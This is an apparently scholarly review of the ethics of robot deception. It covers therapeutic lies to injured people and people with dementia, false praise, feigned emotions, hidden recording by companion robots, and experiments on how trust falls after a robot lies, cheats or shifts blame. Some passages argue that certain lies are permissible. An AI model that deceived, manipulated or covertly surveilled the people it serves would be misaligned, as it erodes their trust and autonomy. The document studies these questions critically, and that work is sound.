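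Rights protect people from well-meant interference as well as from malice, so a rights-based approach should ask whether the person has given up the right not to be deceived, or would if asked. Arkin does not say which theory is correct, and he leaves open whether robots should be given the ability to deceive even if some lies are justified. Santa Clara University's *Older adults, carebots and deceit* takes a position between Kant and the consequentialist John Stuart Mill, but closer to Kant, and allows carer robots to deceive only in very restricted situations.

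In *Robot Lies in Health Care*, Matthias (2015) derives four conditions from an analysis of trust, autonomy and the erosion of trust, instead of choosing an ethical theory. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, a robot's lie must be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent. Matthias thinks a lie that meets his conditions is permissible and sometimes "morally indicated".

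| Test | "It's only a scratch" | "She'll come tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Kant, on Arkin's reading | Wrong | Wrong |
| Rights | Acceptable if she would give up her right to the truth | Depends on what he wanted before he became ill |
| Consequences | Right if it keeps her still and safe | Right if it prevents more distress than it causes |
| Matthias: best interests | Probably met | Met if the truth would make him grieve again |
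| Matthias: autonomy | Met if being calm lets her act sensibly | Hard to meet |
| Matthias: no harm | Fails if she tries to stand on the leg | Fails if he sits up all night waiting |
| Matthias: transparency | Possible afterwards | Possible towards his family, but hardly towards him |

Transparency is the most puzzling condition, since a lie doesn't work if the person is told it is a lie. The robot's maker could warn people beforehand that it may lie, the robot could admit the lie afterwards, or it could keep a record for relatives and staff. Keeping a record guards against abuse, but it isn't transparent to the person deceived.

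Autonomy is also a problem, because deceiving people usually keeps them from making their own decisions. Pugh (2014) argues in *Ravines and Sugar Pills* that a doctor can deceptively prescribe a placebo and still respect the patient's autonomy, on two conditions. First, the doctor must be pursuing the patient's own goals and have good reason to think the patient would value getting better over having true beliefs about the treatment. Second, the doctor must have good reason to think the placebo is necessary. If there were other treatments, the patient might prefer one of them for reasons the doctor had not considered, and the deception would take that choice away.

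The rescue lie largely satisfies the first condition, because almost anyone would rather survive than know the true state of their leg for the next ten minutes. It is harder to justify as necessary, because the robot could instead tell her, if true, that the team is lifting the beam and that she must keep still until they reach her.

The lie to the man with dementia is often unnecessary too. The robot could ask him what his mother was like, or bring out photographs, as carers in Norwegian nursing homes do to distract residents who would otherwise resist being washed. Distraction also manipulates him, but it doesn't give him a false belief about tomorrow. Some patients will keep asking, and then a lie might be all that works. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* proposes a similar limit, "minimally-necessary deception", which would allow carer robots to deceive someone only as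 far as that person's well-being requires.

Robots also cannot use the common excuse that lying saves time. According to Cox and colleagues, carers sometimes lie to avoid lengthy explanations, and some uses of deception may reflect a shortage of staff. A robot with no other duties can answer the same question repeatedly without losing patience or neglecting anyone else.

### False praise for older adults

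Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tested whether a robot's lies help the person deceived. They recruited 34 people aged 58 to 95 (average 69), 30 of whom had never interacted with a robot.

Participants sorted pills into weekly organisers, an exercise for people with Parkinson's disease. At ten random moments they heard a string of letters and had to name the third from the end. In one round, a small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or a disappointed gesture. In the other, a screen turned green or red. The researchers varied the order of the rounds. Half the participants always received honest feedback, while the rest received it only until they had made more than two mistakes, after which the robot or screen treated wrong answers as right. The robot gave false praise only about twice per person on average. It praised the memory answers, not the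 pill sorting, where a hidden mistake would be more dangerous.

The false praise did not improve performance. People who received it from the robot got an average of 5.3 of the ten questions right, compared with 6.6 for those who received honest feedback, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deceived group also rated the task lower on all six workload scales, and the differences for frustration, time pressure and effort were statistically significant.

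Shim and Arkin interpret this as less frustration and more engagement. Lower frustration is plausible, although a standard correction for comparing six ratings would leave only the difference in effort significant. Greater engagement is doubtful, because participants rated how hard they had worked, and people who think they are doing well may stop trying so hard. A good mood is a benefit, but it wouldn't justify false praise in rehabilitation, where the aim is for the patient to improve.

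The researchers also asked participants to rate statements about robot deception from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.24 for the statement that a robot can hide or misrepresent information if this helps humans, and 3.0 for the statement that a robot should always be honest. Shim and Arkin describe the participants as undecided, though an average near 3 can also come from people who disagree with each other. Acceptance of deception rose slightly when the question named a specific context.

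Other people were much less willing to accept false encouragement about the pills themselves. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, surveyed Americans in early 2023 about an instructor teaching a 70-year-old to sort medication. In the two surveys where the instructor was a robot, 86% and 77% of answers opposed deception, compared with 76% when the instructor was human. The most common reason was that a mistake with pills could kill someone. Answers were more evenly split on a robot that deliberately lost a board game to an older person, with 60% in favour in one survey and 52% in the other.

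These results suggest that people consider a lie's risks as well as its purpose. They can accept a lie told to spare someone pain, as a study described in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) found, but reject one told to encourage someone handling dangerous drugs.

### Paternalism, mistakes and consent

Someone who lies to you for your own good decides for you what is good for you. Doctors once did this routinely, but Sharkey and Sharkey observe that lying to sick and dying patients is now uncommon. Some of the people Cruz and colleagues surveyed objected that letting the older player win was insulting and patronising. This objection applies even if the player enjoys winning and never finds out.

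Pugh's conditions offer a reply, because they require the lie to serve the patient's own ends and not the doctor's. This works for the trapped woman, whose ends are obvious. It is harder to know whether the man asking for his mother wants comfort or wants the truth about her even if it hurts.

A robot can also be wrong about the effects of a lie. The woman might try to crawl out because the robot has told her that her leg is fine. The man might refuse to go to bed in case his mother arrives. Another resident, who is less confused, might overhear the robot and start to wonder what it tells her. Cox and colleagues doubt that robots can easily judge how impaired each person is, and so whom they may deceive. A therapeutic lie can also stop working after repeated use, so the robot would have to invent new ones, and it is unclear whether people would accept a robot with that much freedom. Shim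 and Arkin misjudged the effect of a lie in their own experiment. They designed the false praise carefully and expected it to improve performance, but found no improvement.

Human carers make the same mistakes, and a robot may eventually make fewer. But a carer who misjudges one patient can notice and try something else, while a flawed rule in a robot's software may cause the same mistake in every home that uses that kind of robot.

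Consent is a problem in both cases, because asking for it at the time would reveal the lie. Bridewell answers a related worry by arguing that nobody is forced to believe a robot, since people weigh what they hear against its source and context. That argument is fair for someone buying a car but much less convincing for someone in a panic or with advanced dementia, and these are the people to whom robots would tell such lies.

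People could consent in advance. For example, someone recently diagnosed with dementia could say whether they want therapeutic lies later, about which subjects, and who may approve them. This would partly meet Matthias's transparency condition and give the robot evidence of what the person values. One limit is that the person may feel differently years later and be unable to change the instruction. Abdool's University of Waterloo thesis on deceiving patients adds further limits, including the patient's mental capacity, the risk of serious distrust and the absence of any plausible alternative.

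Victims of a building collapse will not have consented to the lie beforehand, but the rescue robot could at least tell the woman the truth once she is safe. Her approval at that point would not be consent. Still, if most rescued people resented the lie when told of it, the robot's designers would know that they had misjudged what victims want.

### What happens to honest reassurance

If the public learns that rescue robots tell badly injured people they are fine, people without serious injuries also have less reason to believe a robot that reassures them. Suppose 60% of trapped people have no serious injury, and the robot truthfully tells all of them they are fine. How much reason they have to believe it depends on how often the robot says the same thing to the other 40%.

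| Share of seriously injured people the robot falsely reassures | Chance that someone it reassures is really all right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One in ten | 94% |
| Half | 75% |
| All | 60% |

In the last row, a victim learns nothing from what the robot says, because she already knew that her chance of being all right was 60%. The policy no longer calms the seriously injured, and it deprives everyone else of good news they could have believed.

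One reply, that victims won't know the policy, may hold for the first few rescues, but survivors will tell other people about it. Cox and colleagues also point out that a robot's conversations would presumably be recorded and traceable to one company. A policy that works only while the public doesn't know about it would also fail Matthias's transparency condition.

The reply is stronger for advanced dementia, because the man asking for his mother may be unable to remember or apply what he once knew about the robot. But people with early dementia may live in the same home and talk to the same robot. If one of them asks whether her husband has called and the robot says he will call tomorrow, she has reason to wonder whether he is dead.

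Confining the lies to certain subjects might be enough. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that white lies reduce trust in a person on the subject they concern, but may not reduce it generally. If your partner always says that your outfit looks good, you can't rely on their opinion of outfits, but you can still believe them about other things. A care home could likewise let its robot lie to particular residents about dead relatives, but never to anyone about injuries or medicines. The home would have to publish this rule and keep to it. Sætra also fears that repeated deception by robots could make people trust each other less, though he presents this as a question for further research.

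He also reports contrary evidence from experiments by Levine and Schweitzer, in which lies told for someone's benefit increased trust in certain games. They distinguish trust in a person's goodwill from trust in their honesty. A robot known for kind lies might lose people's trust in its honesty while keeping their trust in its goodwill. A woman who asked it about her leg would then believe that it meant well without believing its answer.

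## Feigned feelings and hidden capabilities

A robot that tells a man with dementia that his dead mother will come tomorrow misleads him about his mother. If it also lowers its voice and says it is sorry he is sad, it may mislead him about whether it has feelings. Critics of social robots often worry more about what the robots suggest about themselves than about the lies they tell.

Danaher sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about. External-state deception concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a diagnostic robot that misinforms patients about their health to tempt them into treatment they don't need. In superficial-state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state it lacks, for instance by seeming to look at someone when it cannot see. In hidden-state deception, it conceals a capacity or inner state it has, for instance by turning its eyes away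 while a camera keeps recording.

Danaher finds external-state deception the least interesting of these, because the rules for a human who misleads someone about the world should also apply to a robot. More controversially, he argues that simulated feelings are usually not deceptive, and that a companion robot that hides what it is doing betrays its user.

### Can a robot's affection be genuine?

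The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues that robots that cry, laugh or express concern trick people into thinking that the relationship is mutual. She allows that simulated thinking might be a kind of thinking, but insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Danaher replies with a theory that he calls ethical behaviourism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, so we have to infer them from outward signs.
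2. No other evidence, such as what a being is made of or whether it has a brain, outweighs outward signs that are complete and consistent.
3. So if a robot shows complete and consistent signs of a feeling, we are justified in treating that feeling as real when we decide how to act.
4. A sign of feeling is therefore not deceptive merely because a robot produces it. It is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour.

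In support of the first premise, Danaher points out that he knows he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has only his conduct to go on. For the second, he compares a whimpering dog with a whimpering robot. If the robot's whimper fits everything else it does, he thinks only an unjustified loyalty to biology could lead us to ignore it. As for brains, some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like other adults, and nobody discounts their feelings. Danaher asks us to imagine someone who behaved normally with no brain tissue at all. Such a person may be impossible, but he thinks we would struggle to dismiss their apparent feelings. He adds that when we are unsure which beings we have duties to, we should include too many rather than too few.

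The theory concerns evidence, and Danaher leaves open what feelings are. He does not accept every display at face value. Painted eyes, for example, are no reason to think that a robot can see. We should check whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe what they are wearing. A robot that declares its affection but sometimes acts against its user's interests may be a false friend, because its behaviour is inconsistent. If it only shows less care than a human friend would, Danaher calls its affection incomplete but not false.

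This last claim is hard to reconcile with the painted eyes. They are an incomplete sign of sight and don't show that a robot sees, and a few affectionate phrases are likewise too little to show that it loves anyone. A robot that says "I love you" but does little else that a loving friend would do seems to fail Danaher's own test.

The second premise also leaves out how the behaviour came about. Suppose a company programs a robot to whimper whenever its owner puts it down. The robot would whimper whether or not it felt anything, so the whimper is very weak evidence of its feelings. Nobody designed the dog's whimper to make us think it was in pain. Sætra similarly calls social robots sycophantic because they often please people to achieve their designer's goal rather than from any desire of their own.

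An owner who knew nothing about the program might reasonably take the whimper at face value, but the company that wrote the program could not. Danaher could therefore be right about what users are justified in believing even if the company is deceiving them, since a company, like a forger, can deceive people by giving them good reasons to believe something false.

The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel offer another defense of emotional robots. They hold that emotions help people coordinate with each other, and that a robot's emotional display is sound if it does the same. They also think people react to such displays automatically, without forming any belief about what is going on inside the robot. If so, simulated emotion would not be deception on the traditional definition, which requires a false belief. But this argument works only if people form no such beliefs, and some clearly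 do.

### Judging by what happens to the person deceived

Sharkey and Sharkey hold that anyone who believes a social robot has emotions and cares about them is being deceived, even if nobody intended it. They give the example of people with dementia who come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. Some try to feed the doll, or give up their own beds so it can sleep well.

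The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception more narrowly, counting a robot as deceptive only if its designers intentionally mislead people into believing that it is a real human or animal. They argue that Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy, deceives nobody, because it can comfort people who know it isn't a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that Paro still gives some people the illusion that it has a mind.

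They are most concerned about the harm such illusions can do. Children might prefer a robot that always agrees with them, and so miss learning the give and take of friendship. They might confide in an internet-connected toy without realising where their secrets could go. Companies could use a child's attachment to sell things. Families might visit an elderly relative less often because a robot seems to be keeping her company. People might also trust a robot with decisions that require understanding it lacks. For example, a robot minding a child may be unable to tell whether the child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster.

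Sharkey and Sharkey concede that much of this is speculative. An experiment that restricted children to robot friends would be unethical, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as the attachment disorders of children in Romanian orphanages.

Most of these harms do not depend on whether the robot has feelings. The elderly woman loses her family's visits even if the robot's concern for her is genuine. Someone who accepted all of Danaher's argument could still want to restrict emotional robots for children and people with dementia. But judging only by harm overlooks some complaints. If a woman would be appalled to learn that a company had scripted her robot's affection, she has some complaint against the company even if the robot made her happier.

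### Robots in dementia care

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia interacted with robots. More than half of the 21 robots resembled animals. Some robots had breathing movements, a heartbeat or blinking eyes, and many purred, barked or cried.

People often treated these robots as living things. When a baby robot cried, one woman with severe dementia touched its crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Another person thought it was hungry and said, "I can't breastfeed him." A man asked a robot cat what was wrong and tried to help it sit up because he thought it was in pain. Some people became distressed when a robot cat meowed and they couldn't give it what it seemed to want.

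This behaviour doesn't prove that people held false beliefs, because people without dementia also talk to robots and feel sorry for them. Some participants seemed to see a robot as both a machine and a living animal. One told a robot seal "I love you" and, while scratching its tummy, said that its batteries were there. Another recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others.

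Wang and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slower reflection. A purr may immediately give someone the impression of a live cat, and reflection would normally correct that impression. They propose that deception occurs when reflection does not correct it and the person has not knowingly chosen to play along. This definition helpfully separates error from make-believe, but it is difficult to apply. The studies mostly relied on what carers and researchers saw and could not show which features of a robot cause false beliefs.

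The findings also make ethical behaviourism harder to apply in dementia care. Danaher expects people to check a robot's signals against the rest of its behaviour before trusting them. People with advanced dementia, who are the most likely to misunderstand a robot, may be unable to do this.

The benefits are real but not well measured. Many studies described people as calmer, happier or less lonely, and robots often prompted conversations with other people. Only nine studies measured such changes with numbers, and some of their results were not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues think a care home might reasonably use a robot that deceives residents if the therapeutic benefits greatly exceed the ethical risks, but they leave open who should decide this.

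Staff often shaped what people believed about the robots. Thirteen studies reported what staff or researchers said about the robot during sessions. In eight, they described it truthfully or neutrally at least some of the time, but in five they kept up the illusion that it was alive. One staff member told a patient that the robot seal liked him. In another study, staff and an experimenter introduced a robot as if it were a human baby. None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing. Wang and colleagues suggest that carers may go along with a mistaken impression but should not encourage it.

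### Illusion as a joint performance

If carers and users help create the illusion, it may be wrong to think of it as something a designer does to a user. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, develops this idea through a comparison with stage magic that he takes from the software designer Bruce Tognazzini. Tognazzini argued in 1993 that magicians may create illusions as long as they don't claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. Similarly, a designer may give a computer a warm personality if users know it is only a machine.

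Coeckelbergh thinks this makes the audience too passive. A designer writes a robot's behaviour, the robot carries it out and the user responds, so they perform the companionship together. He would ask whether the performance is good for those taking part, rather than whether the robot's emotions are real. For example, it may be fine for an adult, but not for a young child, to share a story of friendship with a robot. He argues that users share responsibility for the performance, although robots cannot, and that designers should leave users room to shape it.

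In an earlier article, *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2011), Coeckelbergh broke the charge of deception into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He dismissed the first because current robots have no intentions and their designers usually want people to accept the robots, not to be misled by them. He answered the second by observing that people happily become involved with characters in films and games, whose emotions are also artificial.

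But filmgoers know they are watching a film. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that people who understand robots can enjoy the illusion as they would a magic trick, but they think this is less likely for young children or older people with cognitive limitations. Someone who doesn't know there is a performance hasn't agreed to take part in it. Coeckelbergh's account therefore fits the residents in one of the dementia studies who chose whether to treat a robot as a cat or a machine, but not the woman checking a robot's nappy.

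Coeckelbergh also counts a company that wants a user's data among the performers. The user may then be a willing partner in the friendship without knowing that the company is collecting her data. We could still criticise the company by asking whether the performance is good, but "deception" describes more precisely what it has done wrong.

### Four levels of humanlike design

A designer still has to decide how human a robot should seem. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) offer a scale based on what a system claims about itself. A system can claim humanlikeness through its looks, speech or behaviour. It can also claim agency by presenting itself as pursuing its own goals, or selfhood by presenting itself as a lasting individual with emotions and desires.

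| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correcting users who infer more | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | When there is a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
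| 3: explicit | Selfhood, including emotions | Replika, a companion chatbot that says it loves and misses its users | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

Babel and colleagues would require informed consent at every level. They want the system to discuss its aims, methods and risks with the user, because people rarely read user agreements. They accept that constant reminders might make a robot less effective as a tutor or companion.

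One sentence can change a system's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" moves from Level 0 to Level 3. If it adds that it is joking and can't love anything, it drops to Level 1. Babel and colleagues apply the scale to earlier experiments, including one in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it told people it would be happy if they used its guess than when it cited its computer vision system. The appeal to happiness comes close to Level 3, so designers who want to persuade people have a reason to move up the scale.

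The scale rates a system's claims without considering whether people believe them. Another experiment used a cleaning robot that asked people to leave the kitchen so that it could finish quickly and party with them afterwards. Babel and colleagues place this joke at Level 3, the same level as Replika's declarations of love. Hardly anyone would expect the robot to join the party, but some lonely people may believe that a chatbot misses them. A designer would need to consider the likely effect on users as well as the level.

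Babel and colleagues call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie", but they say they take no position on whether AI is sentient. If nobody knows whether a system has feelings, a company that makes it say "I miss you" is speaking without regard for the truth, which Bridewell and Isaac call bullshitting, rather than lying in the strict sense. That is still a good reason to object, whether or not machines can feel.

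The consent requirement also fits badly with the exception for saving lives. Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." The robot could not first hold a long discussion about risks and methods with a stranger on a ledge. At most, someone could agree to such measures in advance, perhaps with a therapist.

The levels do not measure what a robot conceals. A robot vacuum cleaner can stay at Level 0 while sending pictures of its owner to strangers. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) describes a case, reported by *MIT Technology Review* in 2022, in which Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners running test software photographed people at home, including young children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some of the pictures ended up in social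 media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people pictured had agreed to be recorded.

### The robot that looks away

Danaher takes his main example of hidden-state deception from a 2017 law review article, *Averting Robot Eyes*. A social robot appears to look away from its user while a concealed camera records her. People normally look away to give someone privacy, so the robot's movement suggests it has stopped watching.

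Danaher first considers the purpose of the recording. A company gathering marketing data could hardly claim to serve the greater good, while a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might, though it would have to answer the usual objections to surveillance. But he thinks a companion robot needs a stricter rule, and he bases his argument on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's theory of betrayal.

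Margalit distinguishes thick relations from thin ones. A purchase in a shop is a thin relation, which ends when both sides have what they agreed on. Families and friendships are thick relations, held together by a shared history, shared meaning and a sense of belonging. Danaher's argument has five steps:

1. People in a thick relation owe each other loyalty, which is harder to override than the duties in a thin one.
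2. Someone betrays a thick relation by giving the other person good reason to rethink what it meant, often by secretly working against them with a third party.
3. Some robots have thick relations with their users, because companies sell them as companions or carers, or because they become part of their users' lives.
4. A companion robot that conceals what it does, against its user's interests, gives her good reason to rethink the relationship.
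5. It therefore betrays her, and we need stricter protections against this than against ordinary deception.

The third step is the most doubtful. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher answers with ethical behaviourism, which holds that if outward signs are enough to justify treating a robot's affection as genuine, they are enough for a thick relation. He recognises that this is ironic, because he thinks critics who consider all robot affection fake cannot easily explain why betrayal by a robot is especially bad.

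A fraudster who courts a widow for her money has never loved her, but she will rightly feel betrayed when she finds out. Danaher says that betrayers commonly send false signals to convince someone that a relationship is thick. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the same kind of trust, so it owes its customer loyalty whether or not the robot feels anything. This argument is more secure because it doesn't depend on ethical behaviourism. It also places the duty on the company, which can change the robot's design.

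The company might reply that the robot owes its loyalty to its maker. Danaher rejects this because the user shares her life with the robot, while the company is an outsider. He admits that a robot could owe loyalty to several users whose interests conflict, but thinks a person with several friends faces the same problem. A family robot would be in a more difficult position than he suggests, because the parents may control its settings, which could prevent it from keeping a teenager's secrets as a human friend can.

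Loyalty to a user can also give a robot a reason to deceive other people. Danaher expects users to want their robots to lie to outsiders for them, as a father might conceal his son's vandalism. A neighbour whose window the son broke would have good reason to object. A rule against betraying the user need not include a duty to lie for her, and would be easier to defend without one.

One alternative is to treat companion robots like lawyers or trustees, who owe their clients loyalty without being their friends. Danaher thinks this could work in some cases, and it avoids the question of whether robots can be friends. However, the law recognises such duties in only a few professional relationships, so it would have to extend them.

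Danaher also considers research by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people expect robots to be more willing than humans to sacrifice one person to save several. This might suggest that people don't expect loyalty from robots. Danaher replies that we can learn little about companion robots from such dilemmas, and that studies of people's expectations cannot settle what robots ought to do. Sætra argues that deception is a betrayal only if the person deceived expected honesty, so a market trader who exaggerates a price betrays nobody where haggling is normal. But someone at home with a robot that has turned its eyes away does expect honesty.

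The Roomba case shows why the stricter rule should not be the only protection. A vacuum cleaner is unlikely to have a thick relation with anyone, so on Danaher's account its owner would have to rely mainly on the user agreement. The people in the photographs had signed such agreements, and many would still object to what happened to them. Putting a hidden camera in a bathroom is a serious wrong even if the machine carrying it has never feigned friendship.

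### Why the two kinds of state are hard to separate

Danaher wants to tolerate most cases where a robot displays states it lacks, but restrict cases where it conceals states it has. He is right that either can occur without the other. For example, a robot with working eyes might also have a secret recorder, while a robot with fake eyes might have no hidden sensors.

Yet the two occur together in the case he cares about most. Sætra points out that a robot doesn't need its eyes to see. Designers can make the eyes meet someone's gaze, follow it to an object or turn away simply because people respond to these movements. Eye contact also makes people more trusting. The simulated gaze hides the camera because the user believes that the robot watches with its eyes, and so thinks it has stopped watching when it looks away.

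Simulated affection can work in the same way. A user who thinks a robot cares about her may tell it things she would never type into a form. A rule that banned secret recording but allowed simulated affection would still leave the company with a powerful way to get people to confide in its product. Designers could do better by making the robot's signals true. If its cameras stopped recording whenever its eyes turned away, people could safely interpret the movement as they already do.

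### How people judged three deceptions

Rosero and colleagues tested Danaher's types on 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three short stories, rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to 100, and rated its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They then suggested a justification and said whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive.

| Type | What the robot does | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
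|---|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells Maria, an elderly woman, that her dead husband is still alive | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| Superficial state | A shop robot says it is in pain while helping Anita, a colleague, move something heavy | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Hidden state | A housekeeping robot secretly records people in a rental home | −74.6 | 78.3 |

The ranking partly matches Danaher's. Participants thought the secret recording was the most deceptive behaviour and approved of it least. They were also willing to accept a robot's lie about the outside world. This fits his view that the ordinary rules apply to such lies, since people sometimes accept them from humans.

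Danaher regards simulated feeling as usually not deception at all, but participants found the robot's claim to be in pain about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, and they disapproved of it much more. They were also no less certain about whether it was deceptive than they were about the other stories, although Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure because researchers disagree about this.

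Danaher could reply that these opinions don't refute an argument about what people ought to believe, and that a single complaint in a shop is too little evidence of pain. But designers who rely on his argument should know that many people will feel deceived anyway.

The study cannot show that the type of deception caused these differences, because it used only one story for each type. The lie protected Maria, the recording served someone else's interests, and the complaint of pain meant another worker had to take over, so people may have been judging who benefited. They might have condemned a lie meant to sell Maria something, or accepted a hidden sensor that called an ambulance. Some may also have been rating a different part of the story, since 28% to 40% of each group did not explicitly identify the behaviour the researchers had in mind.

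The study also did not test the betrayal argument. Rosero and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the recording as a betrayal. However, participants strongly disapproved even though the guests in the rental home had no long friendship with the housekeeping robot. Researchers could test Danaher's claim by describing the same secret recording by a cleaning robot and by a robot companion of several years, and seeing whether people judge the companion more harshly.

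The justifications suggest that people considered the purpose of each deception. For the lie to Maria, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, while only 10 said nothing could justify it. For the recording, 23 mentioned safety or burglary and 15 mentioned checking the quality of the robot's work, but 58 said it was unjustifiable. Opinion on the feigned pain was more evenly divided, with 44 people thinking it might help the robot bond with its colleagues and 38 rejecting any justification.

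Whom participants considered deceptive also varied by story. In the recording story, 111 participants said the owner or manager of the property was deceptive too, and 16 named the programmer or creator. Only 32 thought the robot alone was deceptive. In the other two stories, about three-quarters of participants named nobody besides the robot.

Some of them did so even though they had mentioned that people program robots. Rosero and colleagues connect this with research by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast, who found that students blamed a pre-programmed AI agent for harsh feedback less than they blamed an avatar they thought a person was controlling. People seem less likely to ask who wrote a robot's claim to be in pain than to ask who is watching a hidden camera's recording, so the company behind a feigned feeling may escape blame more easily than the camera's owner.

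## Trust after people discover a robot's deception

The people who condemned the housekeeping robot for secretly recording guests had only read about it. Esposito and colleagues looked for experiments in which a robot deceived the participants themselves, and excluded studies in which participants watched a robot deceive someone else. From 439 database records, they selected 16 studies with 2,663 participants. The studies measured too many different things to pool their results in a meta-analysis, so the review describes a pattern instead. People who noticed a deception often trusted the robot less, but they also often found it more engaging or amusing.

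The total number of participants makes the evidence look stronger than it is. One study accounts for 1,565 of them, and it tested how robots can justify their choices in moral dilemmas, which is quite different from lying. Several other studies had between 14 and 48 participants. The two halves of the pattern also come largely from different experiments. The main exception is the work on deceptive movement, where the same people found a feinting robot both more entertaining and less trustworthy. Kim and colleagues' ice cream robot later had the same effect.

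In one study in the review, deception raised trust. Winkle and colleagues (2021) compared three exercise robots. One said it was pleased and excited to work with the person, another claimed to share their taste in exercise, and a third made no social conversation. People rated the first two as more expert and trustworthy than the third, and did more voluntary repetitions for them. Most participants thought the robots were either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way, so they had not discovered a deception they objected to. A designer can therefore gain people's trust by deceiving them, at least until they discover the deception and object to it.

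### A cheat or a fault?

People can only hold a deception against a robot if they recognise that the robot deceived them. In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had 73 university students play rock-paper-scissors with a robot called Nico. The robot played fairly with some students, sometimes announced a false result with others, and changed its hand with a third group after seeing what the student had played.

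Either trick could turn a loss into a win, but the students interpreted them differently. They usually took the false announcement for a mistake or a flaw in the program. They called the changed hand cheating and described it with active verbs, as something the robot did to win. This inference is reasonable, because a robot with poor vision might well announce the wrong winner, but it is hard to see how a fault would make it switch to the winning hand at the right moment. Students found both cheating robots more engaging than the fair one, although they judged the hand-changer's character more harshly. Short and colleagues didn't measure trust, so their study shows how people decide whether a robot has cheated, but not how the cheating affects their trust in it.

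Marynel Vázquez and colleagues (2011) used a lie that was much harder to notice. Their robot refereed a game of whack-a-mole, in which players race to hit a target. In its dishonest mode, when several players responded within a short window (half a second in one version, one second in another), it gave the win to whoever had lost most often. The 24 students could hardly tell honest refereeing from dishonest. Their trust still fell when the robot went from honest to dishonest refereeing, and rose when it went the other way. Their suspicion grew when the lying began but did not shrink when it stopped. The more suspicious players were also more likely to think the robot was malfunctioning.

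Players were just as willing to play again after the researchers revealed the deception, but this is weak evidence that they still trusted the referee. Nothing depended on who won, and players who thought they had slow reactions liked the dishonest mode because it gave them a chance. Someone willing to play again for fun might still refuse to let the same referee judge a game for money.

Luc Wijnen and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring how much a lie reduces trust. Their robot made a mistake while working with a person, denied it, and blamed the person. Participants also played a trust game, in which they decided how many tokens to give the robot. They gave it significantly fewer after it had shifted the blame, and rated it as less trustworthy, friendly, kind and responsible, though no less intelligent. The number of tokens people give is better evidence than a questionnaire alone,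 and these participants could recognise the lie without being told, because they knew they hadn't made the mistake. But there were only 14 participants, and the robot insulted them as well as lying, so they might also have given fewer tokens to a robot that blamed them rudely but truthfully.

Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi (2023) had a robot give wrong suggestions to people playing a memory card game. The 37 participants became less willing to take its advice and rated it as less reliable and less capable when it was deceptive. A robot that made honest mistakes would presumably have had the same effect, so the experiment can't show that the deception reduced trust more than the wrong advice alone would have.

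### The false police warning

In these experiments, the robot's responses did little to restore people's trust. *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023) tested what a robot might say after being caught in a lie, using a driving simulation with 341 people online and 20 in person. Participants had to rush a friend to hospital and learned that the friend would die if they took too long. A robot assistant then claimed that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of five responses.

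| Response | What the robot said | Did it apologise? | Did it admit deceiving them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only that they had arrived | No | No |
| Bare apology | That it was sorry | Yes | No |
| Basic apology | That it was sorry for deceiving them | Yes | Yes |
| Emotional apology | That it was sorry from the bottom of its heart, and hoped they would forgive the deception | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | That it was sorry, but had feared they would drive recklessly and thought a lie would slow them down | Yes | Yes |

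Trust fell no matter what the robot said. According to Georgia Tech's announcement of the study, the bare apology preserved trust significantly better than the other responses. Esposito and colleagues instead report that it left trust significantly lower than the others did. They may have mistaken a smaller loss of trust for a lower level of trust. The university's account is more likely to be right, because it came from the researchers' own institution and because Rogers called the result worrying for a reason that makes sense only if the bare apology worked.

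When the robot asked participants to slow down, 45% complied in person and 31% complied online. The review describes them as complying with "speeding requests", but they were the people who did not speed. It also says that only 11% of people broke the limit in an earlier test without a robot. The 11% must instead be those who kept to the limit, since Georgia Tech reported that people were about three and a half times as likely not to speed when the robot advised them.

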